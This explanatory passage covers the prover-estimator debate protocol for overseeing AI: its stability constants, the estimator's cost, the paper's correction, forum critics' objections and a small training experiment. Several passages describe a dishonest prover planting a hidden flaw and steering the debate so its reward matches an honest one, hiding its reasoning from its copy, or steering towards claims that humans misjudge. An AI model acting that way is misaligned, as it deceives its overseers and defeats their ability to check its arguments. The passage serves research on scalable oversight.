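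If a share s of the studies is favourable, the same reasoning gives a constant of s / (s − 0.5). The constant is 2 if all the studies are favourable and 11 if 55 per cent are. It hardly depends on the number of studies.

For an argument in which every subclaim must hold, the constant is instead exactly q, the number of subclaims. If all q subclaims are true, an estimator can claim that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim's probability is then off by 1/q, but the parent gets probability 0 although it is true, so the constant is at least q. It can't be higher, because the chance that at least one subclaim is wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances, which is q × ε.

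| What the claim needs | Constant ρ | Honest prover's guaranteed reward after three splits |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of the evidence, and all of it is favourable | 2 | 1/16 |
| A majority of the evidence, and two thirds is favourable | 4 | 1/256 |
| All of ten subclaims | 10 | 1/10,000 |
| A majority of the evidence, and 55 per cent is favourable | 11 | 1/14,641 |

(When one true subclaim is enough, the constant is 1 if the parent is true. If the parent is false, all the subclaims have to be false, and the constant is q again.)

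The thousand-step argument shows what a large constant means in practice. Suppose all 1,000 steps are right, but the estimator still gives 0 for the conclusion, then 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. These probabilities are as consistent as they were for the false argument. The honest prover gains nothing until the human confirms the final step, and then it gains 0.001. The dishonest prover averaged 0, so the protocol rewards the honest prover more, but only by a thousandth of the final stake.

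That is no better than checking steps at random, which also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the single mistake. If the designers set ρ at 4, the estimator would do better by being dishonest here, because an honest estimator would have to concede a reward of 1/256. Setting ρ at 10 makes honesty the estimator's best choice, but lowers the guaranteed reward to 1/10,000. Smaller splits don't solve the problem: splitting the argument in two each time lowers the constant to 2, but reaching single steps then takes ten levels, so the guaranteed reward is 1/2^11, about 1/2,000.

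The debate uses a single value of ρ throughout, so one split with many necessary parts can require a high value for the whole tree. With a low value, a dishonest prover still can't profit, but an honest one may earn less than the protocol guarantees, even when its argument is correct and both models can answer the question correctly. The protocol would then be of little use for such questions.

### The cost of the estimator

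For the soundness guarantee, the estimator needs a number of operations that grows in proportion to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

where n is the length of the question and any operation may call on the prover's own abilities. Most of this cost comes from the joint distribution, which has 2^q entries. The factor q × 2^(3q) is 128 for two subclaims, about 164,000 for five and about 11 billion for ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat q as a small fixed number.

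The margin η adds to the computation required. It must be small compared with the honest prover's reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), so 1/η² grows at least as fast as ρ^(2d). The full tree has q^d leaves, so in a deep tree the proven bound on computation is lower than the computation needed to read every leaf only if ρ² is less than q.

Arguments with plenty of slack can meet this condition. If five subclaims are all true and any three would be enough, the constant is 5/3, and its square is about 2.8. But with a two-thirds majority the constant is 4, so the split would need more than 16 subclaims, and 2^(3q) would then be over 10^15. A split in which every subclaim must hold can never meet the condition, because q² is always greater than q. The formula is an upper limit on what an estimator needs. A trained model might need far less, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

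A 2024 protocol by the same three researchers avoids obfuscation without using probabilities, but its debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. Prover-estimator debate was meant to remove that burden, but so far the theorem shows that it does so only for arguments that still hold if many of their parts fail.

### Making an argument more stable

An honest prover can add independent evidence. Suppose a conclusion needs ten claims, each supported by one piece of evidence that is right 90 per cent of the time. All ten pieces are right 35 per cent of the time. If the prover instead supports each claim with five independent pieces and goes by the majority, each majority is right 99.1 per cent of the time, and all ten are right 92 per cent of the time. To show that a program works, the prover can supply enough tests to make this probable even if the estimator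 doubts each one.

This remedy weakens the guarantee because the protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent. If the five pieces are copies of one source, the majority is right only 90 per cent of the time, and a dishonest prover could present copies as separate evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that when a designer uses voting to get stability, safety also depends on independence, which somebody has to establish by other means.

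Mathematical proofs rarely have spare evidence, since one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. The researchers suggest requiring computer-verifiable proofs in these cases and keeping prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many uncertain observations. This would work well if most questions clearly belonged to one kind or the other, but they call that an optimistic hope. A safety argument for an AI system could easily mix both.

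### The correction and the critics

The first version of the paper, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues posted in June 2025, had an error in its main theorem's definition of stability. A revision in July 2026, with three more authors, corrected the definition and the proof. The guarantees and resource requirements given here come from the revision.

Most of the public criticism came before the correction. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarised the first version on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. In that version, the estimator gave each subclaim a probability conditional on the earlier ones instead of giving a joint distribution over all of them. The two carry the same information if the estimator covers every combination of earlier answers. Barnes and Christiano had proposed the same remedy in 2020, because an honest debater who knows that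 exactly one of two claims is false can't express this by giving each 50 per cent.

In the comments, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought the protocol didn't solve the examples from 2020, and called the paper's title somewhat misleading. As she understood the definition of stability at the time, it ruled out any argument in which errors add up, including proofs that need every step. The revised definition allows such arguments, with a constant of q, but the reward for honesty is then so small that her objection still largely applies.

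Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, asked why the result shouldn't count as significant progress, given that obfuscation now threatened only completeness. Barnes replied that she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem. A judge could be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the hard part is accepting the honest arguments that look the same. By that standard, the theorem makes progress on arguments that have more evidence than they need, but very little on long chains of necessary steps.

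Whether this matters in practice depends on how often a model has knowledge but no stable argument for it. Barnes thought it quite possible that the honest debaters in the physics experiments had simply used poor tactics and could have drawn more on independent lines of evidence. She also saw another way forward in a protocol that can detect whether the debaters would have known where to find a flaw if there had been one. This is the difference between the short proof that a primality test works and the search for a factor, and the theorem doesn't use that difference.

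A commenter called Gurkenglas asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes the two models have the same abilities, as they would if both were copies of one model, and that the estimator may need to see the prover's reasoning or context. He agreed that the guarantee fails if the prover is much stronger. In the thousand-step example, a prover that had planted the mistake itself could steer every debate to a sound step. If it said "too low" there, it would earn 0.001 from the human judgement, the same as the honest prover gets against the same probabilities, so we could no longer distinguish the two by their rewards. To prevent this, the estimator would have to discover what the prover knows. The theorem doesn't cover a model that can hide its reasoning from its own copy, which is a serious restriction for anyone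 worried about deliberately planted errors.

The human judging the leaf can also be wrong. Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people consistently rated unpleasant claims as improbable. The prover writes the subclaims, so it could steer the debate towards claims that people misjudge. The estimator would then lose either by disagreeing with the human at the end or by being inconsistent earlier to match the human's verdict. Irving replied that biased judgements would spoil the result even if people checked every leaf, so this is partly a separate problem, though some protocols might resist certain kinds of bias. He called it a big issue and was particularly concerned about using such methods to supervise AI systems that do safety research, because people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

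Irving works at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists what would together give the model the right training signal: debate itself, a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and a guarantee that training explores enough of the possible behaviours. Even a perfect estimator would therefore be only one part of the institute's safety argument.

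### Training models to play the game

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the only published attempt to train language models in this protocol. The training used reading-comprehension questions about passages of several thousand words, and the root claim was that a given multiple-choice answer is correct. Two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, played the prover and the estimator, and larger commercial models stood in for the human judge at the leaves.

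Following the theory, the researchers updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover only after every fifth, so that the estimator could adapt to each new version of the prover. Neither learned much. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving, and its accuracy stayed around 0.6. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far it had moved from the original model stayed almost flat. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The largest took four days to train for 120 rounds.

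A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model suggests why. The first subclaim didn't represent the root claim, and the leaf had little to do with the subclaim above it. The estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, even though it was given the passage. A theorem about stable splits has little bearing when the prover can't produce a relevant split.

Guan and Hou conclude that the game's incentives are structurally mismatched with what models learn through gradient-based training, and they say that scale alone doesn't explain the mismatch. Their experiment can't show that, because the models were small, the trees were shallow, and the judge's verdicts were noisy. They acknowledge all three limitations and say the result doesn't refute the theory. They also write in the abstract that the agents settled on strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but a prover that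 barely changed during training can't have learned to exploit much.

The training also differed from the protocol. The estimator learned from verdicts on the subclaims, with a Brier score as its loss. In the protocol, it learns only from the rewards that it and the prover exchange, and a human judges only the last subclaim on each path. The difference matters because the protocol is meant for hard questions, where labels for the other subclaims would usually be unavailable.

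Guan and Hou didn't build arguments with deliberately hidden flaws or measure obfuscation, so their results don't show whether an estimator could resist it. No published experiment appears to have tested a trained estimator against a prover that tries to hide a flaw.
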